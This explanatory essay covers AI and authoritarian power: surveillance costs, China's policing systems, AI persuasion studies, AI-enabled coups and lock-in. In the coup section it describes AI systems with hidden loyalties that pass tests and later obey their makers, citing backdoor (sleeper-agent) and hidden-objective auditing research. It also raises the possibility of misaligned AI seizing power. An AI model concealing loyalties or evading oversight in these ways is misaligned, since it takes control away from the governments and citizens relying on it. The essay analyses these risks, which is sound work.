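Direct rule by an AI company is the least supported scenario. The East India Company conquered places where it could defeat the local rulers and its own government was months away by ship. AI companies have their offices and data centres inside powerful states, which can seize them, cut off their electricity or arrest their executives. The companies also have no soldiers and cannot levy taxes. This could change if machines replaced soldiers and the manufacturer secretly kept control of the machines, but that would be a coup, and the company would not need to be rich to carry it out.

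A state can control its companies almost completely, as China does. The US government has less power over American companies. Anthropic defied it, won one of its two cases and stayed in business. Hegseth could deprive Anthropic of military work but could not make it accept his terms. Anthropic's rivals openly spend money to defeat politicians they dislike.

An alliance between AI companies and governments fits the evidence better than either extreme. Governments want the best AI before their rivals get it, and companies want contracts, electricity and favourable laws. Carvalho explores an extreme scenario in which this bargain grows until the largest AI companies become public-private partnerships inside the security state, with special legal treatment because of competition between the US and China. The exchange of staff and the Pentagon's classified AI work are early, modest signs of such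 a partnership. For now the state is the stronger partner because it can choose between several suppliers. A company that was years ahead of its competitors, instead of months, could demand much more.

In the third step of the scenario, citizens can lose influence even if no company captures the government, because officials who want more control over the public have their own reasons to buy the technology. An alliance between a company and the government wouldn't necessarily be safer for citizens than corporate rule. Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance was a small check on the state, and the antitrust case against Standard Oil was a larger check on a company. Both checks were possible because the companies and the government were willing to fight each other.

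## How does AI help governments control citizens, and how well does it work?

A government that wants to stop a protest has to find out who is planning it. Police used to do this by following people, opening letters and paying informants. That took so much labour that even brutal governments could watch only some of their citizens closely. With AI, the same process needs fewer people. It has four stages:

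1. Cameras, phones, websites and government offices record where people go, what they write and whom they contact.
2. Software or officials match each record to a named person, for instance by comparing a face in a video with identity-card photos.
3. Software or officials flag the people who look dangerous or disloyal.
4. The state acts on the flag by deleting a post, issuing a fine, sending an officer to someone's home or making an arrest.

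Before today's AI, governments could collect huge amounts of data but struggled to use it. The US National Security Agency (NSA), for example, was recording far more than its staff could analyse. The journalist James Ball worked on the 2013 leaks about the agency's mass surveillance. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) recalls that when the NSA had to justify the programme to Congress, it could show only that it had helped to catch one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group.

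AI makes the biggest difference to matching and flagging, because people used to have to look at the pictures and read the messages themselves. Facial recognition became reliable enough for wide use in the 2010s, and language models can now do similar work with text. Software can also delete a post or send a fine without human help, but police officers still have to make arrests.

### The cost of reading everything

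The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly 180,000 informants in 1989. The country had some 16 million people, so about one person in 60 was a Stasi employee or informant.

Suppose a government wants to read everything that 10 million people write. If each writes 5,000 tokens a day (about 3,750 words), the daily total is 50 billion tokens. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so the government would need more than 300,000 full-time readers. A language model that costs $0.10 per million tokens could read it all for $5,000 a day.

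The price depends on the model. The two named models in this table are small or cheap ones from late 2025, at the prices their makers charged when they released them:

| Model | Price per million tokens read | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very cheap model | $0.10 | $5,000 | $1.8 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.28 | $14,000 | $5.1 million |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $50,000 | $18 million |

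Anthropic doesn't allow customers to use Claude for this, but a government can run DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. For comparison, an agency with as many officers per citizen as the Stasi would need about 55,000 officers for 10 million people. Even at $10,000 each, they would cost $550 million a year.

The comparison overstates what AI can do, because Stasi officers also searched homes, interrogated suspects and recruited informants, who reported conversations that nobody had written down. The government must also obtain the messages, which is easy if it controls the companies that carry them, but apps that encrypt messages between users are a serious obstacle. Still, once a government has the messages, it can use AI to read all of them instead of choosing whose to read.

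### When most flags are wrong

Finding a few dangerous people in a large population is hard even with an accurate system. Suppose the police are looking for 100 violent plotters among 10 million people, using a system that flags 99 percent of plotters and clears 99 percent of everyone else. It will flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct.

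Checking the list with a second system that was just as accurate and made unrelated mistakes would reduce it to 98 plotters and about 1,000 innocent people. But two systems often make the same mistakes. For example, both might flag a joke about a bomb.

Critics often use this arithmetic to argue that mass surveillance wastes police time. That argument is strong in a country with independent courts, but in China a wrongly flagged person has much less chance of clearing their name. In *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) note that Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024 and convicted 99.7 percent of defendants. A Chinese official may also get into more trouble for missing one protest organiser than for frightening a hundred people who had no plans to protest.

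A repressive government may also be looking for a much larger group, such as everyone who dislikes it. If 1 million of the 10 million people do, the same system will correctly flag 990,000 of them and wrongly flag 90,000 others. About 92 percent of the flags are then right, although the system is no more accurate than before.

False alarms do cause problems for such a government. It needs officers to visit 100,000 homes, and people who get into trouble despite obeying have less reason to obey. A response that takes little effort, such as a warning, reduces both problems. Ryan and colleagues report that during China's "White Paper" protests against Covid lockdowns in 2022, the authorities traced even protesters who had covered their faces, then went to their homes and told them not to protest again.

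### Does facial recognition prevent protests?

The best evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of police purchases of facial recognition across China. It combined records of 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 with nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog. Simply comparing places would be misleading because police buy more AI where they expect trouble, so places with a lot of facial recognition could have more protests even if the technology worked.

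To address this problem, the researchers used local weather. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, conditions such as rain and thunder affect whether it also breaks out in a particular area. The weather is unrelated to how the area is governed, so it works a little like a natural experiment.

Unrest led local police to buy more facial recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras over the following three months. Facial recognition then seemed to work, since weather that favoured unrest led to fewer incidents in areas where police had bought more of it. An increase in these purchases of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much areas differ) reduced the effect of such weather by a quarter, or by half when police had bought cameras too. Cameras alone had no clear effect, so the reduction probably came from being able to identify the people in the pictures.

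AI purchases by other government departments didn't have this effect, which makes it less likely that the effect arose because areas with more police AI were richer or better run. But police purchases of AI weren't effectively random, as the weather was, and a police force that buys facial recognition might become stricter in other ways at the same time. The data on unrest also come from news reports, which censors can suppress, but the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently from one another.

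A year after buying AI technology, police forces were hiring fewer people, and more of the new staff worked at desks instead of on patrol. This supports the claim that AI reduces the labour needed for repression. But Beraja and colleagues write that China's stability does not yet depend mainly on AI.

The police contracts also helped the companies that won them. Two years after a first contract from an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, many of them for ordinary commercial customers. It was also three times as likely to start exporting. So government spending on repression can fund better technology, which then makes repression easier.

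Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 international deals for the technology between 2008 and 2021. Chinese firms made 250 of them and American firms 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China in years when they had unrest, but strong democracies were not. Unrest didn't lead to more imports of other advanced technology, such as robots.

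Strong democracies bought more surveillance AI than other countries, averaging 18 deals each compared with 8.5. Purchases by autocracies and weak democracies were high only relative to how little other advanced technology they import. When these countries bought Chinese systems during unrest, their political institutions tended to get worse around the same time. That doesn't show that the systems caused the decline, because leaders who are dismantling democracy would have many reasons to buy them anyway.

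### Xinjiang

The harshest documented use of these methods is in Xinjiang, in north-western China, where the authorities have held very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps. Police used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined identity checks, phone data, vehicle records and notes from home visits. In 2019, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's police app and found that it prompted officers to investigate people for lawful behaviour, such as using an unusual amount of electricity or avoiding the front door.

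According to a leaked Chinese government bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps and put another 706 in criminal detention. About two-thirds of those flagged lost their freedom within days, too quickly for anyone to have examined their cases properly.

Xinjiang is a poor example of AI replacing police, though, because the detention campaign there depended on an enormous number of people willing to carry it out. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found that the region advertised around 100,000 security jobs in about a year from the summer of 2016. Officials collected much of the data themselves, at checkpoints and in people's homes, and the software helped them choose whom to detain.

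China continues to surveil minorities. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a study by the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a US research group, of more than 300,000 procurement records. The study covers surveillance projects in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Procurement records are good evidence of what the authorities want, but they don't show whether the equipment works.

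### Language models in censorship and policing

AI now does much of the work of online censorship in China. Ryan and colleagues found that it scans huge amounts of material and can delete a banned post within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship tools to smaller companies, which are legally required to monitor their users. But companies were still looking for human censors, in more than 100 job advertisements, to make the cultural and political judgements that software gets wrong.

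Police departments have started to use language models too. In February 2025, the city of Hangzhou added a DeepSeek model to its "City Brain", a system that combines data from across the city. That month, police in Weiyuan County said their own DeepSeek system could analyse suspects' movements and the features of their vehicles. Prison officials in Fujian province use DeepSeek to combine inmates' family backgrounds, messages and risk reports into profiles. Ryan and colleagues think language models are still at an early stage in the City Brains, where they are probably most useful for handling large amounts of data and helping officials act on it quickly.

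Chinese officials see this partly as a way around their own bureaucracy. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a report for the US research institute RAND, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) explain that Xi Jinping has centralised authority over internal security without uniting the many agencies that do the work. AI platforms let the leadership see more of what is happening without reorganising those agencies. They warn that these platforms, which are meant to remove existing weaknesses, could create new ones.

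China's ethnic unity law, in force since the summer of 2026, makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and forbids parents to pass on ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that only AI could supply enough labour to enforce rules this broad. They may be right about online posts and schoolwork, but AI can't monitor what parents say at home unless something records it. Most commercial models are also poor at Uyghur and Tibetan. The Chinese state is paying for better ones because companies have little reason to build them.

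AI companies outside China have caught some users using their products for this kind of work, which used to take analysts days. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a group in China, apparently aligned with the government, had used Claude to compile files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan organisations and Falun Gong practitioners. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) adds that the group collected birth dates, social media accounts and floor plans of religious buildings.

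OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), but OpenAI learned a good deal about other operations from status reports the user had asked ChatGPT to edit. In Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo calls these operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", so they still needed a lot of people and money, at least in early 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic could find these users because the models ran on computers where the companies could check for misuse, but they would not have found a police force using an open-weight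 model on its own machines.

### Exaggerated accounts of Chinese surveillance

China's social credit system is mainly a collection of blacklists and compliance records, many of them about companies. The government does not give every citizen a national score that falls when they jaywalk or criticise the Communist Party, although many foreign accounts say it does. The best-known blacklist is for people who ignore court orders to pay their debts, and courts have stopped them from buying plane and fast-train tickets millions of times. Some cities have tried out their own points schemes for residents, and officials often recorded the points by hand.

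The Chinese government encourages some of the exaggeration. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) describes billboards that appeared to use facial recognition to show the faces of jaywalkers, when people had actually sorted through the photos. Police officers also wore smart glasses that could recognise a face only if the person stood still for several seconds. The technology has improved a lot since then, but many of the success stories still come from the police. For instance, a newspaper run by the Ministry of Public Security reported in 2020 that Hangzhou's system had recognised a fugitive in the street and officers had arrested him within 17 minutes. The story may be true, but we can't tell from it how often the system fails.

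A government benefits from a reputation for seeing everything, even if the reputation is undeserved. People who believe a camera can identify them may stay away from a protest whether or not it can. Foreign reports that exaggerate a surveillance system's abilities can add to this effect.

### Data that governments can buy

Democracies have some of the same technology, and the US government can get much of the data without a warrant. In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's location history from a phone company. But apps also collect locations and sell them to data brokers, and federal agencies have bought this data on the theory that a purchase is not a search.

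In 2023, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that three of the department's agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), had broken privacy rules when they bought phone location data. In January 2024, Senator Ron Wyden published a letter in which the NSA confirmed that it bought some Americans' internet records. ICE gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million in April 2025 for a system that combines data to help the agency choose whom to deport.

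Anonymous phone location data used to be of limited use because someone had to work out whose phone was whose. AI can help identify the owners by comparing the data with social media posts, shopping records and number plates for thousands of people at once. Ball imagines a government using this method to identify the organisers of a protest before it starts, while hundreds of fake AI personas join their private chat groups. Ball calls this a "near-future hypothetical" but argues that all the technology already exists and only policy and budgets prevent it.

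Government surveillance faces important obstacles in the United States. Courts can throw out evidence and order people released, journalists can report on the surveillance, and voters can remove the officials who ordered it. Suppliers can also object, as Anthropic did when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. But the law does little to restrict the government's use of data it buys, and people can't challenge a search in court if they never find out about it.

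### Can AI change what people think?

A government that could change people's minds would have less need to frighten them. In one-to-one text conversations, AI already changes people's minds more effectively than the best human persuaders researchers could find. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that argued for it, then rated their agreement again.

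Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else. AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent ended up supporting it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

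AI had the advantage mainly because it could supply more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it, but a government wouldn't impose those limits.

Those participants had agreed to discuss politics, which most people rarely do with a chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion during ordinary use. Before the experiment started, 3,160 American voters used a general-purpose chatbot for four weeks. For some of them, the chatbot then spent eight weeks covertly arguing against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used a normal chatbot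 for those eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind.

The single open conversation moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 1 point, and the true effect could have been zero. When the researchers combined three questions, they did find a small effect, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

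The hidden arguments had few chances to work, because after five weeks only a third of the participants assigned to receive them had seen any mention of basic income. The share rose to 60 percent after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Even if the whole effect came from those 60 percent, the effect on them would be about a sixth as large as that of one open conversation.

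This may be why persuasive AI hasn't visibly changed politics. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that any campaign or intelligence agency can now use such systems, yet there is no sign of them working outside experiments. Simon (2026) also thinks, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, that it may be hard to turn this ability into real influence. The lack of examples is only weak evidence that successful secret campaigns are rare, because they would be difficult to detect. But the low exposure that Velez and colleagues found is a good reason to expect few of them.

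Velez and colleagues conclude that an AI company would have to persuade people openly, which regulators could restrict and customers might resent. An authoritarian government has less to fear from regulation or resentment. It could put political conversations with a chatbot into every school and workplace, and make all chatbots promote the same views so that users couldn't switch to one that disagreed. Nobody has tested whether this would work. People who know that the state is trying to persuade them may just learn to give the expected answers without changing their minds.

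Censorship may be easier than persuasion because most people don't go looking for political information. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools to get around China's internet controls, and reported in 2019 that access alone had almost no effect on what the students read. Students who were also encouraged to read foreign news kept reading it, and their views of the government changed. A censor can therefore keep most people away from sensitive material by making it slightly inconvenient to find, without convincing them of anything.

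### What frightened people don't say

Fear also makes it harder for rulers to learn what their people think. Suppose a government measures opposition by reading everything its citizens write, and finds that 2 percent of them criticise it. That could mean that 4 percent oppose it and half of them say so, or that 40 percent oppose it and only one in 20 of those dares to say so. The text looks the same in both cases, and a better model can't recover opinions that people never wrote down.

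Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could make this old problem of dictatorship worse. Democracies learn of their mistakes through elections, the press and open argument. A dictator who has silenced these might rely on AI instead, but the AI learns from data that fear and censorship have distorted. Its output then falsely reassures the dictator, and the resulting policies distort the data further. Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts argued in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023) that repression changes what people write, and therefore what a model can learn from it.

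East Germany shows how misleading official information can be. In the local elections of May 1989, the government announced that nearly 99 percent of voters had supported its candidates. The Berlin Wall fell six months later. The Stasi knew the result was false and had warned party leaders about growing discontent, so part of the problem was that the leaders wouldn't listen, which AI wouldn't fix.

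But hiding opinions does much less to protect a protest organiser. People can hide what they think more easily than where they go, whom they call or what they look like, and police can use these details without knowing how popular the government is. Beraja and colleagues studied this kind of identification, and it seemed to work. Fear hurts a government more when it needs honest reports about a failing harvest, a new disease or a corrupt official.

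A government can also allow some complaints. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors often left harsh criticism of officials online but removed posts that might bring people together in the streets. The leadership could still learn which officials were causing anger. Language models make such selective censorship easier because they can separate complaints from calls to action in far more posts than human censors could read.

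## Can authoritarian control come about without the earlier steps?

Chinese police were buying large amounts of facial recognition technology by the late 2010s, when the official urban unemployment rate was about 5 percent. The true rate may have been higher, but AI had clearly not caused mass unemployment. The suppliers weren't especially rich either. SenseTime, one of China's largest facial recognition companies, took in about $500 million in 2020 and made a heavy loss. Beraja and colleagues found that police contracts helped such companies develop new products. The state's demand for control therefore helped to build the companies, whereas in the four-step story AI companies become rich before state control follows.

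Governments can also become more repressive with little help from AI. Freedom House (2026), a US group that rates political rights and civil liberties, found that freedom declined in 54 countries in 2025 and improved in 35, the 20th consecutive year of overall decline. It blames military coups, violence against peaceful protesters and attacks on constitutional safeguards, all of which long predate computers. The share of people living in countries it rates "Free" has fallen from 46 to 21 percent in two decades, though most of that drop comes from its 2021 downgrade of India. Authoritarian governments restrict the internet largely to stay in power, according to Kian Vesteinsson of Freedom House in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2025), and they had that motive long before anyone grew rich from AI.

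So authoritarian control can come about without the first two steps. But mass unemployment and very capable AI could still affect how complete that control becomes.

### What mass unemployment would change

People without jobs can't strike. In August 1980, strikes that began at a shipyard in Gdańsk forced Poland's communist government to accept an independent trade union, Solidarity, which soon had about 10 million members. If machines had been running the shipyards, the workers would have had much less bargaining power. But strikes were not enough once the government was ready to use force. In December 1981 the army imposed martial law and arrested thousands of people, and Solidarity didn't get another chance until 1989.

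Unemployment also causes unrest, which gives rulers a reason to buy tools of control but can bring them down. In Bangladesh, student protests in 2024 began over quotas for government jobs, at a time when many graduates couldn't find work. The government shut down the internet, and its security forces killed hundreds of people. Then the army decided not to fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the country. *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2025) reports that Bangladesh then made that year's largest improvement in internet freedom. It did so again in *Freedom on the Net 2026* (Freedom House, 2026).

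Job automation and state control of citizens are connected mainly because the same technology would make both possible. AI that can do most paid work can also do most of the work of police officers, clerks and, with suitable robots, soldiers. Such machines would have helped Myanmar's generals, who seized power in February 2021 with an ordinary army, lost thousands of soldiers to desertion, and began conscripting young people in 2024 because they were short of troops. On this view, mass unemployment would be a warning that rulers might soon be able to do without human forces, even if the unemployment itself didn't help them.

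The second step, corporate power, may be unnecessary even if AI does most jobs. In Carvalho's extreme scenario, elites could abandon democratic institutions once they no longer needed other people's work, even if many AI companies were competing. If he is right, competition wouldn't be enough to protect citizens.

### Soldiers who don't follow orders

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out of the building, but that he hadn't. Inside, 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. The court attributed the quick vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

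A plot that needs many helpers is fragile even if most of them are loyal. If it needs 20 commanders, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing or warning somebody, the chance that all 20 cooperate is about 12 percent. If AI reduces the number of commanders to three, the chance rises to about 73 percent.

This calculation assumes that officers decide independently, which they usually don't. Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups for his book *Seizing Power* (2014), argued that soldiers mostly try to join the side they expect to win. A few early refusals can therefore ruin a plot, and a convincing show of strength can make nearly everyone join it.

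An officer's refusal doesn't always stop a crackdown. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. China's leaders sent him to prison and found other commanders. But because they didn't have obedient machines, they had to keep looking for people who would obey, and they couldn't be sure of finding them.

Developers could train AI systems to reject illegal orders. Such systems might be more reliable than frightened conscripts, but citizens would then depend on whoever controlled the training.

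### How a small group could seize power with AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of an established democracy. Three conditions would make this much easier.

One route is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. A president could replace officials and soldiers with systems that follow the president's instructions and ignore courts and legislators. This might look like an efficiency programme or ordinary respect for the chain of command. By the time the president gave an illegal order, the people who might have refused it would already be gone.

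Another route is AI with hidden loyalties. Executives or engineers could build a system that behaves normally in tests and works for the government for years, but obeys its makers when they decide to act. Researchers have already created simple versions of this concealed behaviour. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure computer code when told that the year was 2023, and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

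Inspectors can sometimes find a hidden aim. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained a model to have one and gave it to four teams to inspect. Three teams discovered the aim. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not examine its internal workings or training data, did not. A plotter would try much harder than these researchers to avoid discovery, so a government that can only chat with the AI it buys has little protection. 80,000 Hours adds that AI systems that help build their successors could pass on a secret loyalty.

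The remaining condition is exclusive access. A few people in a company or a government could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons, persuade officials or break into computers. They wouldn't need to build an army if they could hack the military's AI systems and disable or take control of them. This would be far more dangerous if one group had a lead of years instead of the usual few months.

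A coup of this kind needs much less automation than the gradual scenario. 80,000 Hours points out that several past coups needed only a few battalions, because the plotters persuaded other forces not to intervene. A few battalions might have 2,000 soldiers, a tiny fraction of a country's workforce. A capable force of military robots could therefore exist long before AI had taken over most paid work, and there might be no economic warning of it.

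But a few battalions can succeed only if everyone else stands aside. People are much less likely to do so in a mature democracy, where coups almost never happen and most officers would regard the new rulers as criminals. The plotters would need either much larger automated forces or a military that had already automated much of its work. Taking over one government would also leave the rest of the world outside their control.

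Plotters would also have to trust their AI systems. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* warned that a human who attempts such a coup makes it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotter can't use many people to keep the AI in check. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead, which could lead to an AI takeover that no human wanted.

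### Would a dictatorship backed by AI last?

In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter for a 2008 book on global catastrophes, the economist Bryan Caplan asked how long totalitarian governments can survive. He noted in extracts on Econlib (2005) that the main totalitarian governments of the 20th century were fairly short-lived. The Nazis ruled Germany for less than 13 years before losing World War II. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let its people live more normal lives after Mao.

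Caplan thinks the problem for a regime that wants to last is finding new leaders as committed as the old ones. They may lose faith in the system if the regime exposes them to ideas from freer countries, but shutting those ideas out risks letting the country fall behind its rivals. Caplan therefore worries most about technology that solves this succession problem, and about moves towards a world government, which would have no rivals to fall behind.

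On Econlib in 2008, Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly, that is about half a percent per century. He admitted that the estimate was a guess, and he made it long before today's AI.

AI might solve the succession problem by making succession unnecessary. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe how a government could preserve its aims after its founders died. It would store a detailed record of those aims, perhaps including an AI that could answer new questions as the founders would have. It would keep many copies in different places and compare them to correct any that had changed. AI systems would run the government according to the record, check each other, and replace any system that began to drift. Finnveden and colleagues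 think such an institution could last for millions of years if no outside power could defeat it.

Lasting that long requires almost complete control over everyone who might interfere, and a dictator's own allies are the greatest danger. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed only 32. Cameras that identify protesters don't help much against a general or a security chief. AI would protect a dictator better if it also watched the elite or did their work. But somebody has to maintain the AI, and anyone who can change its instructions can replace the dictator. A ruler could give that job to AI too, but then no human could correct the system if it were misaligned.

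The dictator's allies also have to accept the arrangement. Generals and relatives who hope to rule next have good reason to stop an ageing leader from naming an AI system as successor. If several of them control different AI systems, they can fight over power much as their predecessors did.

North Korea shows that a family can sometimes manage succession without AI. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, one participant suggests that dictators usually get rid of anyone as ruthless as themselves, leaving only milder successors. A ruling family can avoid this by raising its own brutal heir, although another participant doubts that inheritance is a good way to select one. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, although South Korea, next door, is now far richer. This is evidence against Caplan's idea that freer rivals gradually weaken such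 regimes, at least when a regime has nuclear weapons and a powerful neighbour that doesn't want it to collapse.

The strongest objection to permanent rule is still that foreign rivals could overthrow the regime. *AGI and Lock-In* describes an institution that nobody outside can overpower, and a dictatorship in one country wouldn't meet that condition. *Stable totalitarianism* ranks the problem below the most urgent ones, partly because a regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world and then entrench itself. A national dictatorship backed by AI is much easier to imagine. It might last longer than most past dictatorships, since 80,000 Hours is probably right that strikes and uprisings would lose most of their force if machines did all the work and fighting.

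A ruler with nothing to fear might have less reason to censor people or torture dissidents, and could let everyone live in comfort. 80,000 Hours takes this possibility seriously but doesn't find it very reassuring, because some rulers are cruel out of spite or fanaticism. Citizens would also have no way to hold a kind ruler, or that ruler's successor, to any promise.

### How the gradual and deliberate routes meet

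The two routes would give people different amounts of time and different things to watch for:

| | Gradual loss of influence | Deliberate seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Years or decades | Perhaps days, after months or years of preparation |
| AI it requires | Systems that do most paid work | Systems that can replace or defeat key soldiers and officials |
| Warning signs | Labour share falls; AI companies supply most tax revenue | One leader gains sole command of military AI; a developer blocks inspections or keeps its best system for a few people |
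| Useful safeguards | Wider ownership of AI; stronger democratic rights | Audits for hidden loyalties; AI that refuses illegal orders; protection for whistleblowers |

A basic income would do nothing to stop a coup, and inspections for secret loyalties wouldn't help workers whose wages were collapsing. Some safeguards would help with both dangers. Buying AI from several independent suppliers, for example, protects a government from pressure by one company and makes a single hidden loyalty less likely to reach every important system. Open reporting of what AI can do and who uses it would also help.

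The routes could easily merge. An army that replaces soldiers with AI to keep up with a rival may have no plan to overthrow anybody, but a later president who wanted to seize power would then only need to change whom the systems obey. The gradual story also lacks a person who cancels the elections, and a deliberate plotter could be that person. The plotter would have a better chance in a country where machines had already replaced the people who might refuse.

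Hadshar's Apex scenario combines the routes in a different order from the four-step story. Apex gains its place in government before unemployment rises, and its executives never need a coup because the government's AI systems secretly favour the company.

80,000 Hours expects power grabs, concentrated wealth and public confusion to make each other worse. A group that seizes an important institution can use it to get richer and then buy more influence, and people who don't understand what is happening can't organise against it. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which of the three problems matters most.

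Some safeguards against one plotter would help another. Closer government supervision of AI companies would make a coup by executives harder, but could give officials the access they need for their own. A single national AI project might reduce the pressure to rush and help keep dangerous technology away from terrorists, but it would put the best AI under one command. Even publicising the danger could give ambitious people ideas or convince them that they must seize power before somebody else does.

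## Would people notice a gradual slide and stop it?

A coup might be over in days, but a gradual slide takes years, so people who dislike it have time to object. Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this makes the gradual scenarios unlikely to come true as written. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, he objects that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues both show society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition.

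### The feedback that gradual scenarios leave out

Jedlička argues that in both scenarios feedback only makes things worse. Workers who lose their jobs also lose political influence, and governments then do less to protect the jobs that remain. But the job losses could also slow automation, if angry voters elect a government that taxes or restricts AI.

Jedlička traces the omission to technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He prefers Alex Roland's image in *War and Technology* (2016), in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

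Opposition to AI depends partly on how people interpret events. If customers believe a sound bank is failing, they can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, what the public believes about layoffs may matter more than what caused them. Employers can blame AI for layoffs that have other causes, so anger at AI could grow faster than the job losses it causes.

Beliefs can then turn into organised movements. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on AI companies, facing a resistance movement of people who have lost work or independence. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

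Countries will also differ. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers, China's Communist Party can control both the technology and the public debate about it, and the United States has relied mostly on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss of influence.

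Finally, people will have personal relationships with AI. Jedlička cites a 2026 experiment in which children became attached within days to robots that couldn't speak. Some people may defend AI systems they feel close to, while others may resent being told what to do, a response psychologists call reactance.

These reactions could begin before very advanced AI exists. Many writers use "technological singularity" for a point at which AI starts to improve explosively and transforms society. Jedlička's "social singularity" is a sudden break in how society behaves, caused by people expecting such AI. The reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protests or slow regulation alone wouldn't count. It might prevent the AI that people expected from being built.

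There were small signs of this in 2026. Share prices fell after Citrini published its memo about 2028, though other news may have contributed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a September essay in which Amodei asked the industry to pace itself. But companies kept releasing stronger models within weeks of each other. Expectations can also speed up AI, because investors hope for enormous profits and governments fear their rivals. Jedlička allows for this too, which makes the idea hard to test, because a society could count as an example whether it raced ahead or stopped.

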